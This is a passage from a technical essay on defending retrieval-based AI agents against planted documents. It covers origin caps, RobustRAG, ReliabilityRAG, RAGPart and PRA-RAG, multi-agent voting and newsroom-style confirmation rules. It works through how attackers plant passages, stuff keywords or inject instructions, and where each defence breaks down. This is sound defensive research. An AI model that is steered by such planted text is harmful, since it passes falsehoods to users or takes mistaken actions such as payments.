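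| Quota and instruction | 1.18 | +0.02 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

The instruction did little without the quota, leaving scores of +0.26 and −0.29. The full defence also reduced the slant in four other models, though in one of them the reduction under one of the two attacks was too small to be sure of. When no documents had been planted, the defence improved the answers' coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, with no clear change in accuracy. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5 per cent of the time the model needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took almost a second, or 16 per cent of that time.

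MMR let in the fewest planted documents, which is evidence against the concern that it favours attackers. However, these attackers were not trying to exploit it, and their documents were slightly more alike than the human-written ones. MMR also left more slant than the quota did when the planted documents opposed a proposal, because five documents can differ in wording and still take the same side.

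A cap on origins would have done little here. Even without a defence, fewer than two of the five documents were planted on average, and a cap of two would have changed only the questions with three or more planted documents. The quota, however, could be satisfied by one organisation writing all five documents, with two in favour, two against and one neutral.

The quota also depends on the classifier labelling each document's position correctly. On a question about electronic voting machines, it labelled two planted documents that supported the machines as opposing them, because the documents fiercely attacked online voting, the alternative. They filled the two places reserved for opponents, and the number of planted documents rose from three to four.

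A quota for diversity of opinion suits questions about what people should do or value, but on a question of fact it can give a false claim more weight than it deserves. If 18 reports attribute a fire to faulty wiring and two attribute it to arson, a rule that reserves two places for each side would present the causes as equally well supported. An origin cap would let the agent read ten separate reports that all attribute the fire to wiring. For a policy question, an agent may need both rules, the quota to set which views it reads and the cap to stop one organisation from supplying them all.

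### Counting over the whole task

Even if each search is limited to a few documents from any one origin, that origin can still supply many over a long task. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) ran seven research agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require many searches. The agents averaged between 14 and 78 searches per question and received five documents per search. With a cap of one document per search, a single origin could still supply an average of 78 documents per question to the agent that searched most.

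The agents' search habits make this kind of build-up more likely. Soudani and colleagues found that later searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analysed more than 14 million real search requests, found that agents mostly narrowed their queries or moved to a neighbouring topic, and broadened a query in fewer than 11 per cent of cases.

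The program that runs the searches should therefore keep one count per origin for the whole task. Suppose it allows each origin two passages per search and four in total. If origin A reaches four after two searches, the program replaces A's results in every later search with results from other origins. The program should also leave out any passage the agent has already read, because repeating it would make the same evidence more prominent.

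With a fixed total, the agent may use up A's allowance on background material and then find that A has the best passage on the main question. Giving A a separate allowance for each part of the task would help, but an agent that split its task into 20 parts could then read 80 passages from A. The developer still needs an overall limit, perhaps reserving some of it for the main question.

Tracking a whole task need not slow the agent much. Soudani and colleagues built a controller that tracks how many new documents each search finds and how much of the question the agent has covered, then has the agent continue, change direction or stop. It added about 10 per cent to the time agents took per question but cut the number of searches by about a third on average. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose by an average of three percentage points. The controller calls a language model repeatedly, whereas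 counting passages takes almost no time once the program knows their origins. However, the controller measures novelty by counting documents, so an agent that kept finding new pages from A would appear to be making good progress.

The count also has to cover what the agent stores. Suppose it reads four passages from A, saves a note summarising them and deletes the originals. If the note doesn't record its origin, the agent may later mistake it for its own finding and read four more passages from A to check it. Each stored note should list the origins behind each claim, and retrieving the note should count towards the limit for each of those origins. If the note is kept after the task ends, the list has to be kept with it. Agents that divide a task between them need to share one count, since five agents with separate allowances of four could together read 20 passages from A.

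## Combining the evidence so that no source outweighs the rest

A cap limits how many passages an origin can supply, but not how much any one passage influences the model once it is in the prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with Mistral-7B, a small open model that read ten search results per question. It answered 69 per cent of questions about recent news correctly. When the team added one passage arguing for a false answer, which even a cap of one passage per origin would have allowed, accuracy fell to 16 per cent and the model gave the attacker's answer to 80 per cent of the questions.

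Isolate-then-aggregate designs avoid this by having the model answer from each group of passages separately. A planted passage can corrupt its own group's answer, but that answer has to outweigh the others to change the result.

### Votes from separate data

The approach comes from a defence for image classifiers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training pictures into separate parts, train one classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. A hash function assigns each picture to a part based only on its content, so adding a picture cannot move the others to different parts. One planted picture can therefore corrupt only one vote.

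Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 choosing cat, 16 dog and 4 fox. Each corrupted classifier can move a vote from cat to dog, which narrows cat's lead of 14 by two. After six such changes cat still leads by 24 to 22, and a seventh produces a tie. The vote can tolerate six planted pictures, or seven if the rule for ties favours cat. In general, it tolerates half the winning margin, rounded down, minus one if that would produce a tie that the leader loses. Altering an existing picture can count as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data and affect a second classifier.

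The vote could withstand more than 500 planted training images, whatever they contained, for at least half of the test images of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was nine. When classifiers often disagree, the vote's margin is narrow and gives little protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence of this kind could achieve. If it is right, partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

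### Counting keywords

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG was the first defence to give this kind of guarantee for generated text. When the answers are multiple-choice options, it simply takes a vote. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says "I don't know". The system ignores the passages that produce no answer.
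2. The system extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. It counts each one once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself.
3. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold, which for short answers is 20 per cent of the number of answers or three, whichever is lower.
4. The model answers the question again, this time from the surviving keywords and without any passages.

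Suppose an agent asks what started a factory fire and gets ten answers, and the threshold is two. The second column of the table assumes that one passage is planted. The third column assumes that the same origin has planted a second passage, which replaces the one that gave a cigarette as the cause.

| Keyword | Count with one planted passage | Count with two planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring | 6 | 6 |
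| Overheated motor | 2 | 2 |
| Cigarette | 1 | 0 |
| Arson | 1 | 2 |

Two planted passages are enough to get "arson" past the threshold, though one is not. The last step makes this worse, because the model receives the surviving keywords ("arson", "faulty wiring" and "overheated motor") in alphabetical order and without their counts. Nothing in its input shows that faulty wiring had three times as much support as arson.

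The threshold also falls when few passages answer the question. With five answers, the threshold is one, so a keyword from a single planted passage meets it.

To work out a guarantee, the system considers everything an attacker could do with a given number of passages. In the example with one planted passage, the system always keeps "faulty wiring" and "overheated motor", because the attacker cannot lower their counts, and it never keeps an invented cause. The attacker can only affect whether the system keeps "cigarette", by adding a second mention. That leaves two possible lists of keywords, and the system runs the model on both. If both answers are right, no single planted passage can make the answer wrong. When the attacker can affect more than 15 keywords, there are too many lists to try, and the system gives no guarantee.

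### Choosing each word by a sum

RobustRAG's other method, secure decoding, works while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Secure decoding calculates these probabilities separately for each passage, adds up each token's probabilities, and picks the token with the highest total. If the top two totals are too close, it picks the token the model would have written without any passages.

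Each passage adds a probability to an answer's total, so one planted passage can add at most 1. If nine honest passages give "wiring" a total of 6.2 and "cigarette" 1.1, one planted passage can cut the lead from 5.1 to 4.1 but cannot reverse it. To guarantee that the leading answer wins, its lead among the honest passages has to exceed the number of planted passages plus the margin that the system treats as too close to call.

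Keyword counting works with any model. Secure decoding needs access to the model's probabilities, but it loses less information in long answers. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, another model scored them 78 out of 100 without a defence, 71 with secure decoding and 65 with keyword counting.

### What RobustRAG's guarantee is worth

With keyword counting, Mistral-7B answered 71 per cent of the RealtimeQA news questions correctly when there was no attack, slightly more than without a defence. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38 per cent of the questions against any single planted passage among the ten. For multiple-choice versions, where the system only had to count votes, the guarantee covered about 70 per cent.

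The remaining questions had no guarantee, but many of their answers stayed correct under the attacks the team tried. In a test of 100 questions, when one passage supported a false answer, accuracy was 72 per cent and the attack succeeded 15 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent. The test counted any answer that contained the right one as correct, so an answer that named both wiring and arson would have passed.

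The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that only one passage in ten is bad. Xiang and colleagues defend this assumption for web search, where a good search engine should keep most planted pages out of the top results. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows and disappears when they make up half of the ten, as expected from the rule that honest origins must outnumber captured ones.

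Keyword counting takes eleven model calls per question instead of one. The first ten are short because each reads a single passage, and they can run at the same time. On one graphics processor, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an undefended system.

### Finding the largest set that agrees

Reducing a passage to keywords discards most of what it contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead gets an answer from each document separately and uses these answers to choose which documents the model should read together. It drops documents that produce no answer, and a small language model checks every pair of remaining answers for contradictions. The system then selects the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other, preferring the set with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie.

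Suppose five documents answer the question about the fire. The first and fourth, both planted, blame arson, and the other three blame wiring. The largest consistent set contains the three honest documents, so the model never sees the planted ones. If the fifth document is missing, each side has two, and arson wins the tie because a planted document ranks first. Favouring high-ranked documents makes sense when rank is hard to fake, but Germain's hot dog article shows that faking it may be easy on an obscure question.

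With a perfect contradiction checker, the system keeps all the honest documents and no planted ones whenever fewer than half are planted. The honest documents agree with one another, so they form a consistent set. A planted document contradicts all of them, so any consistent set that includes one contains only planted documents and is therefore smaller.

Shen and colleagues also consider checkers that make mistakes, as real ones do. They prove that if up to a fifth of the documents are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough, the chance of a planted document getting through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. For smaller numbers of documents, they simulated a checker that wrongly found a contradiction in 5 per cent of pairs of honest documents and missed 20 or 40 per cent of real contradictions. Planted documents rarely got through until they made up about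 three of ten documents, or seven of twenty.

The team tested the system with GPT-4o-mini on sets of ten documents, in which either the first or the last contained an injected instruction. The news questions are scored by the percentage answered correctly, and the biographies are scored out of 100.

| | News, no attack | News, first | News, last | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, first | Biographies, last |
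|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy here when there is no attack, and it avoids RobustRAG's large loss on biographies. It needs eleven language model calls for ten documents, plus up to 45 quick comparisons by the contradiction checker. Trying every possible subset is fast for 20 documents, which have about a million subsets, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra document.

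When there are 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents, get one answer from each sample, and look for the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other. Each document is 10 per cent less likely to enter a sample than the one ranked above it. The top document has about a 10 per cent chance of being picked in each of the 40 draws, so a planted document ranked first would appear in about four of the 20 samples. If it were ranked last, it would almost never appear. GPT-4o-mini answered 77 per cent of the news questions correctly with no attack or with the planted document last, and 69 per cent with it first.

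The proof assumes that planted documents contradict honest ones. Shen and colleagues argue that they must, because an attacker wants an answer that the honest documents would not have produced. This holds when a question has one answer, such as the cause of a fire, but not when it asks for a list. A page that recommends an invented restaurant doesn't contradict the honest pages, so it can join the largest consistent set and reach the model with them.

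### Cheaper defences that work on embeddings

Two other designs avoid the extra language model calls by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG requires each document to answer the question on its own and makes too many model calls for ordinary use. Their RAGPart instead protects the search from documents that an attacker has stuffed with text so that they match a query they otherwise wouldn't.

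RAGPart splits each document into, say, five fragments and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings of every combination of three fragments, which gives ten versions of the document. The system searches once for each version and keeps the documents that appear most often in the ten lists of results.

If an attacker has stuffed two of the five fragments, nine of the ten trios contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. RAGPart's analysis assumes that averaging neutralises a single stuffed fragment, which would leave seven of the ten searches unaffected by the stuffing. Even then, the strict voting guarantee holds only when the search returns one document. When it returns more, a stuffed document can rank lower in enough of the searches to be included.

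In tests on two document collections, RAGPart reduced the retrieval of planted documents under all four kinds of attack. It adds no language model calls, but the index must store ten embeddings per document instead of one. It cannot stop a document that states a plain falsehood, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, because every fragment of that document is relevant to the question. An agent that uses someone else's search engine could not apply it.

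*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages after retrieval. The system forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight passages and uses the passages' embeddings to represent each group as a point. It looks for the smallest ball, centred on one of the points, that contains more than half of them. The group at the centre should resemble the majority. The system then averages that group's embeddings, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the model.

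The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted text. With eight passages, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the method can tolerate only one. Tan and colleagues planted 20 per cent of the passages in their tests. That is between one and two passages out of eight, so some of those tests may have gone beyond the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far an attacker can move the combined embedding but does not ensure that the answer will be right. In tests under attack, the average limit ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, depending on the model, the questions and the attack. Embeddings at 90 degrees to each other have no similarity by the usual measure, so limits of this size allow a very large change in meaning.

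The measured results are much better than the guarantee. These are for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article:

| | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural Questions** | | | |
| No defence | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% |
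| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| No defence | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer least often, but on HotpotQA it was also right much less often than RobustRAG. With another model, Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was more accurate than RobustRAG under attack on both datasets. PRA-RAG has the language model write only one answer, so it took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

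### Forming the groups by origin

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG all limit the influence of a given number of passages or documents, but one origin may supply several of them. Their guarantees limit an origin's influence only if the system groups them by origin.

Retrieved passages can outnumber their sources even when an attacker has planted only one page. Most retrieval systems split documents into chunks, often with some overlap so that no sentence loses its context. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) points out that overlapping chunks can give one manipulated claim several chances to be retrieved. A single web page could then supply two of the ten passages, which is enough to get "arson" past RobustRAG's threshold.

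RobustRAG can put several passages in a group, but it fills the groups in rank order. In the earlier example, an agent reads ten passages: five from origin A, two from B, and one each from C, D and E. A's passages might rank first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth.

| How the system forms groups | Number of groups | Groups containing A |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per group | 10 | 5 |
| Pairs in rank order | 5 | 5 |
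| One group per origin | 5 | 1 |

Pairing the passages by rank puts A in every group. With one group per origin, A has one vote in five, and the other four can outvote it. If the attacker also controls B, the three honest origins still win three to two, provided they all yield the correct answer.

Grouping by origin also takes five isolated calls instead of ten, and it puts chunks of the same article back together. This should help the model, since Xiang and colleagues found that larger groups generally gave better answers when there was no attack. But the developer has to adjust the thresholds. With five answers, RobustRAG's usual setting keeps a keyword that appears in only one of them, so an attacker who controls one group could add any keyword. Raising the setting from 20 to 40 per cent would require two origins for each keyword, but it would also remove a real restaurant that only one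 site had reviewed.

ReliabilityRAG also needs to compare only one answer per origin. An attacker has no reason to make their own pages contradict one another, so four of them form a larger consistent set than three honest documents from separate origins. With one answer per origin, the attacker's four pages count once. In PRA-RAG, two planted passages from one origin are enough to void the guarantee for eight passages. Capping each origin at one passage before forming the groups would prevent this.

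The rule for assigning documents to groups should not depend on anything an attacker can easily change. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues) groups similar documents and gives each group to a separate model. This helps by putting near-copies together, but an attacker can defeat it, like other similarity-based methods, by rewording the copies.

Origins are harder to change, but the agent has to identify them correctly. If it fails to recognise a copy, it puts the copy in a separate group, and the original source gets a second vote. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, in which several agents check where documents come from and a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items, scores their credibility. The design is Byzantine-tolerant, meaning it should work even if some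 participants lie. Wang and colleagues report that it withstood attackers even when the data was unevenly distributed. But an agency story and a newspaper's copy of it would still not be independent, even if both had high credibility scores.

The costs and guarantees differ enough to matter when choosing a design:

| Defence | What the guarantee covers | Language model calls for ten passages |
|---|---|---|
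| RobustRAG, keywords | The worst possible answer, for a given number of planted passages | 11 |
| RobustRAG, secure decoding | The same | About ten predictions per token |
| ReliabilityRAG | Keeping planted documents away from the model, if they contradict honest ones | 11 |
| RAGPart | The choice of documents, if the attacker has stuffed few of a document's fragments | 1 |
| PRA-RAG | How far planted passages can move the combined embedding | 1 |

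RobustRAG's guarantee is the most useful of these for an agent that mostly needs short factual answers, because it applies to the answer itself. ReliabilityRAG suits longer reports better, as long as the agent has another defence against added claims that no other source contradicts.

### Questions that need several documents

Reading each document in isolation works badly when no single document contains the answer. Suppose a user asks who represents the town where the factory burned down. One document names the town and another names its representative. A model that reads only one of them has to say "I don't know", though it could answer easily if it read both. ReliabilityRAG lets the model read documents together at the end, but only after dropping any that could not yield an answer on their own.

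In Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA without an attack, the effect of keyword counting on accuracy varied by model. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 55 to 57 per cent but cut Vicuna-7B's from 55 to 44 per cent. Mistral may have known some of the answers already or found them in a single article. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG only for questions that one passage can answer.

They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and applying the defence to each part. The agent would first ask where the fire was, combine the isolated answers, and then search for that town's representative. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) shows how a program can manage the splitting. In one example about racing drivers, it runs two searches, and a final step combines their answers without seeing any documents. If a search produces no answer, the program repeats it with ten results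 instead of five. The system does not isolate the documents within each search, so a developer would have to add that.

Splitting a question into parts also weakens the guarantee. If each part had a 38 per cent chance of a guaranteed answer, independently of the other, both would have one only 14 per cent of the time. An attacker could target whichever part had fewer honest sources. Splitting also increases the number of calls, to about 23 for a question with two parts and ten passages for each.

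Grouping sources by origin helps when both facts come from the same publisher. When they come from different publishers, the agent could establish each fact separately, then combine only the results in a single prompt. It should then tell the user which sources supplied each fact and that it made the connection between them itself.

### Agents that read the same documents

When several agents answer the same question from the same documents, a planted passage can reach all of them, so they may not correct one another. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material made the final decision.

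*TriShieldRAG* (2026) shows why a developer cannot rely on disagreement between models to detect planted documents. A panel of models answered questions from the same retrieved documents. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the panel scored 0.94 when no documents were planted and 0.84 when 80 per cent were. When all of them were planted, agreement rose to 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time, because the documents all supported the same false claim and gave the models no conflicting evidence.

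The panel's strongest model, a version of Claude, sometimes gave the right answer or flagged a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Giving its vote more weight cut support for the wrong answer from 67 to 55 per cent, low enough to trigger a new search. But the system then threw out the genuine document because it contradicted the planted documents, which were in the majority.

Adding agents does not solve this. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when all the agents work from the same fixed representation of the evidence, some errors will generally remain however many agents vote. Their answers alone cannot show whether a consensus is correct. Using different models helps less than it seems, even on tasks without planted text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones even when they were unanimous,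 and that 16 were worth 4.7.

Some systems favour documents that turn up in more than one search. *CARA* (2026) runs several search agents and ranks an item higher when more of them find it. *TRACE* (2026), a system for searching digital archives, puts documents accepted for several sub-questions at the top and calls this convergent evidence. Both rules are sensible for judging relevance but do little to establish truth, since a page may turn up repeatedly only because it is easy to find, like the user-written pages that Zhang and colleagues' research agents kept retrieving.

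The simplest remedy is to assign each origin to only one agent, as Deep Partition Aggregation does with training pictures. Each agent then sees less, and some may have too little to answer from. Limited sharing can be a reasonable compromise. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several classifiers in a controlled way and obtains stronger guarantees than strict separation does.

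The same arithmetic as for a cap shows how much sharing a group of agents can afford. Suppose nine agents vote, and an agent answers correctly unless it has read a captured origin:

| Agents that may read each origin | Votes one captured origin can change | Captured origins withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

These limits fail if the agents talk before they vote, because one agent can pass a planted claim to the others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one early, confident and wrong message can produce many dependent votes. It describes intervening in the discussion to see which votes change, then discounting those votes. Agents can avoid much of the problem by voting before they talk.

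The notes that agents pass to one another should show the origins of each claim and which connections an agent added itself. For example, three agents may cite different documents for the claim that a factory's owner started the fire, while all relying on one agent's guess that an insurance payment was the motive. Counting the documents would suggest three independent confirmations, but the notes would show that the connection came from an agent rather than from any of the documents.

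## Requiring independent confirmation before the agent asserts or acts

The demand for independent confirmation comes from newsrooms, where the written rule is less strict than its reputation suggests. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, a guide for its news website from the 2000s, makes two independent sources the basic rule but allows exceptions. A BBC correspondent counts as reliable alone, and so does an Associated Press report of a White House statement. For breaking news, one source may be enough if the story clearly names it, rather than just writing "reportedly", and says the claim is unconfirmed.

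The BBC's *Breaking News* says correspondents can be trusted because they check their facts before filing. Anonymous sources face a stricter test because readers cannot judge them. AP's *when is it ok to use anonymous sources* says the agency routinely asks for more than one independent source for anonymous material, and that a manager must approve its use. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when a trusted source has direct knowledge, and only after special authorisation. It also forbids reporters to write "sources" when they have only one.

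The number of sources a newsroom wants depends on how well placed each source is and whether anyone will take responsibility for the claim. Newsroom guidelines are less flexible about attribution. A newsroom may publish a claim it could not confirm only if it tells readers where the claim came from.

The BBC guide also says that if the Press Association, a British news agency, seems to have taken a story from a local newspaper, editors should hold it until they have confirmed the facts or obtained new quotes, because a story gains credibility when the BBC runs it. An agent that publishes an unconfirmed claim can also give it undue credibility, since another agent may find the published claim and count it as a second source.

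The two-source rule owes much of its fame to Watergate. In *All the President's Men* (1974), Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein of the Washington Post recall an unwritten rule against printing an allegation of probable crime unless two sources confirmed it. The rule did not prevent their best-known mistake. In October 1972 they reported that H. R. Haldeman, President Nixon's chief of staff, controlled a secret campaign fund, and attributed this to grand jury testimony. Several people had seemed to confirm Haldeman's role, but Hugh Sloan, the campaign treasurer who had supposedly testified about it, had not, because nobody had asked him.

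The story made two claims, and the reporters had good support for only one. One of their confirmations came from a lawyer who misunderstood Bernstein's instructions. Bernstein said he would count to ten and the lawyer should hang up before then if the story was wrong, but the lawyer got this backwards. An agent makes a similar mistake if it counts a page as support merely because the page does not contradict the claim.

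### A hundred reports from one informant

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. In 2005, the presidential commission on weapons intelligence found that nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence interviewed him but would not let American officers question him directly. It passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. Under a rule that only counted reports, the claim would have seemed well confirmed, even though these reports all relied on the same man.

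A few other informants seemed to support him. One had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this man was a fabricator but never recalled his original report, which analysts used again in the October assessment. Another informant withdrew his account a year later, after the invasion.

Tracing origins would have reduced the hundred reports to one, but it would not have exposed the other informants, who were separate people. The unrecalled report is another reason for an agent to record origins in its stored notes, so that if an origin proves unreliable, the agent can find every note that depends on it.

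### What each confirmation is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a second source should raise an agent's confidence in a claim. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a source that is right 65 per cent of the time reports that it is true. The report multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86, which makes the claim 65 per cent likely. Each further independent report from an equally reliable source multiplies the odds by the same amount, but a copy of an earlier report doesn't change them.

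| Reports that agree | All independent | All copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 65% |

The claim's initial probability matters as much as the number of reports. If that probability were 10 per cent, three independent reports would raise it to 42 per cent, and the agent should still think the claim probably false. The agent would need nine such reports to reach 95 per cent.

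Better sources are worth more than extra ones. A single source that is right 90 per cent of the time makes an evenly balanced claim 90 per cent likely, which is higher than the likelihood given by three independent sources that agree but are each right only 65 per cent of the time. Two independent 90 per cent sources that agree raise it to 98.8 per cent. This supports the newsroom exceptions, since a correspondent who saw the event can be better evidence than several people who heard about it.

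Separate reports from one source are stronger evidence than copies of a single report, but weaker than independent reports. Shao and colleagues calculated how much each report adds, using the correlation between one report being right and another from the same source being right. At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much evidence as an independent one, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. Together, the three reports raise the probability of a claim from 50 to 74 per cent. At a correlation of 0.6, they raise it to 69 per cent, little more than one report would.

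These figures describe honest mistakes. The 65 per cent accuracy rate does not apply to a planted passage, and an attacker will make the passage agree with whatever else they have planted. The agent therefore needs a minimum number of origins as well as a probability.

### From a draft to a checked claim

An agent can apply the rule to each answer before it sends it:

1. Split the draft into claims that could be true or false separately. "Arsonists started the fire, which injured 12 people" contains at least two.
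2. List the passages that state each claim. A passage that is merely consistent with it does not count.
3. Trace each passage to its origin, using the credits and copy detectors, and merge the ones that share an origin for that claim.
4. Count the remaining origins, and look for any that contradict the claim.
5. If there are fewer than two, search again.
6. After a fixed number of searches, assert the claim, attribute it or leave it out.

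The wording of the second search affects what it finds. If the agent searches for "factory fire arson", it will mostly get more copies of the agency story. A query such as "factory fire investigation findings" gives evidence for and against arson an equal chance of appearing. Reuters likewise asks its reporters to try to disprove a story as well as prove it.

What the agent may write depends on what it has found:

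| Evidence for the claim | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Two or more independent origins, and no serious contradiction | The claim, stated as fact |
| One named origin with direct knowledge | "The fire service says the wiring was faulty" |
| One origin with no clear way of knowing, or with something to gain | The claim, its source and a note that the agent found no confirmation, or nothing at all |
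| Independent origins that disagree | Both versions, with the source of each |
| No origin that states the claim | "I could not find out" |

Germain's hot dog ranking belongs in the third row. Attribution lets the agent pass on useful information that it cannot confirm, so the rule withholds less information than it would if the agent could only assert a claim or stay silent. However, people may ignore the caveat, and another agent may drop it when summarising the answer. The agent should therefore store each claim's status as data, separately from the sentence.

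Some claims need no second source. A company's own website is good evidence of what the company says about itself, so the agent can rely on it alone to report that the firm claims to be the market leader, but it needs more than one source to assert that the firm is the market leader.

### A higher bar for actions

An agent can express doubt in an answer, but it must either make a payment or not, so the evidence it needs before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a correct action gains one unit and a mistaken one loses nine, acting is worthwhile only when the claim is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. Starting from even odds, reaching that level takes four independent reports that confirm the claim and are each right 65 per cent of the time. If a mistake loses 99 units, the agent needs 99 per cent confidence and eight such reports. Few claims have eight separate origins,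 so for serious actions the agent has to find more reliable sources.

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills receives an email from a supplier with new bank details. The same details appear on a web page linked in the email and in a second email from the supplier's finance director. Anyone who had broken into the supplier's email system could have produced all three. The agent should check the details through a channel that the sender could not have set up, for example by having someone call the phone number in last year's contract.

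A workable policy has three levels. The agent may rely on one source for steps it can easily undo, such as saving a draft or running another search. It needs two independent sources for steps that are awkward to undo, such as cancelling a booking. For steps it cannot undo, such as sending money or deleting records, it needs confirmation through a separate channel and a person's approval. If confirmation is missing, the agent should wait rather than assume the claim is false, because refusing to act can also do harm. For example, an attacker could capture the agent by planting a denial that makes it ignore a genuine safety warning.

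### Do models discount copies on their own?

Developers might not need to require independent confirmation if they could trust the model to notice when several reports have one source. Metales and colleagues tested four models with 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. The models had to answer true or false, and could rely only on reports from invented outlets. With no reports, they accepted at most 1 per cent of the claims. In some tests the prompt included a note that all the reports were reprints of one agency story, or a table that listed the same original source for each.

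| False claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Copies and note | Copies and table | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. Llama seems to have responded mainly to the outlets' names, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted claims from a single report so often that adding copies could hardly raise the rate.

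Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of a report provide the same evidence as one, so the model should have accepted about 64 per cent of the claims, as it did after one report. It accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. In effect, it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. A mistaken provenance label could make a model like this discard accurate news.

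Much of the overreaction disappeared when the models could also answer "unsure". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer to every claim that came with the note. Without the note, copies of a report still made the models answer "unsure" less often. phi4 answered "unsure" to 68 per cent of the claims after one report and only 4 per cent after three copies.

Prior knowledge gave some protection. Three copies of a false claim raised phi4's acceptance from 7 to 24 per cent when the claim contradicted facts the model was likely to know. All four models are now well behind the best, and because the people in the test were invented, the models lacked context they would normally have. The results apply better to obscure questions, where capture is easiest, than to well-known facts.

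### Repetition against reputation

An agent might still be safe if its model gave good sources enough weight to ignore repeated claims from a poor one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. Each model had to choose between conflicting values in two tables about a fictional person, place or product. The models generally favoured tables from government bodies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

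The researchers then repeated the social media user's table. Although both copies named the same user, all 13 models now preferred that user's version to the government's. The repetition shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, almost as much as the 34 points when the second copy named a different user. When one table carried the names of both users, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of users named as its source.

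An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, which, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. It also worked for source types absent from the training examples.

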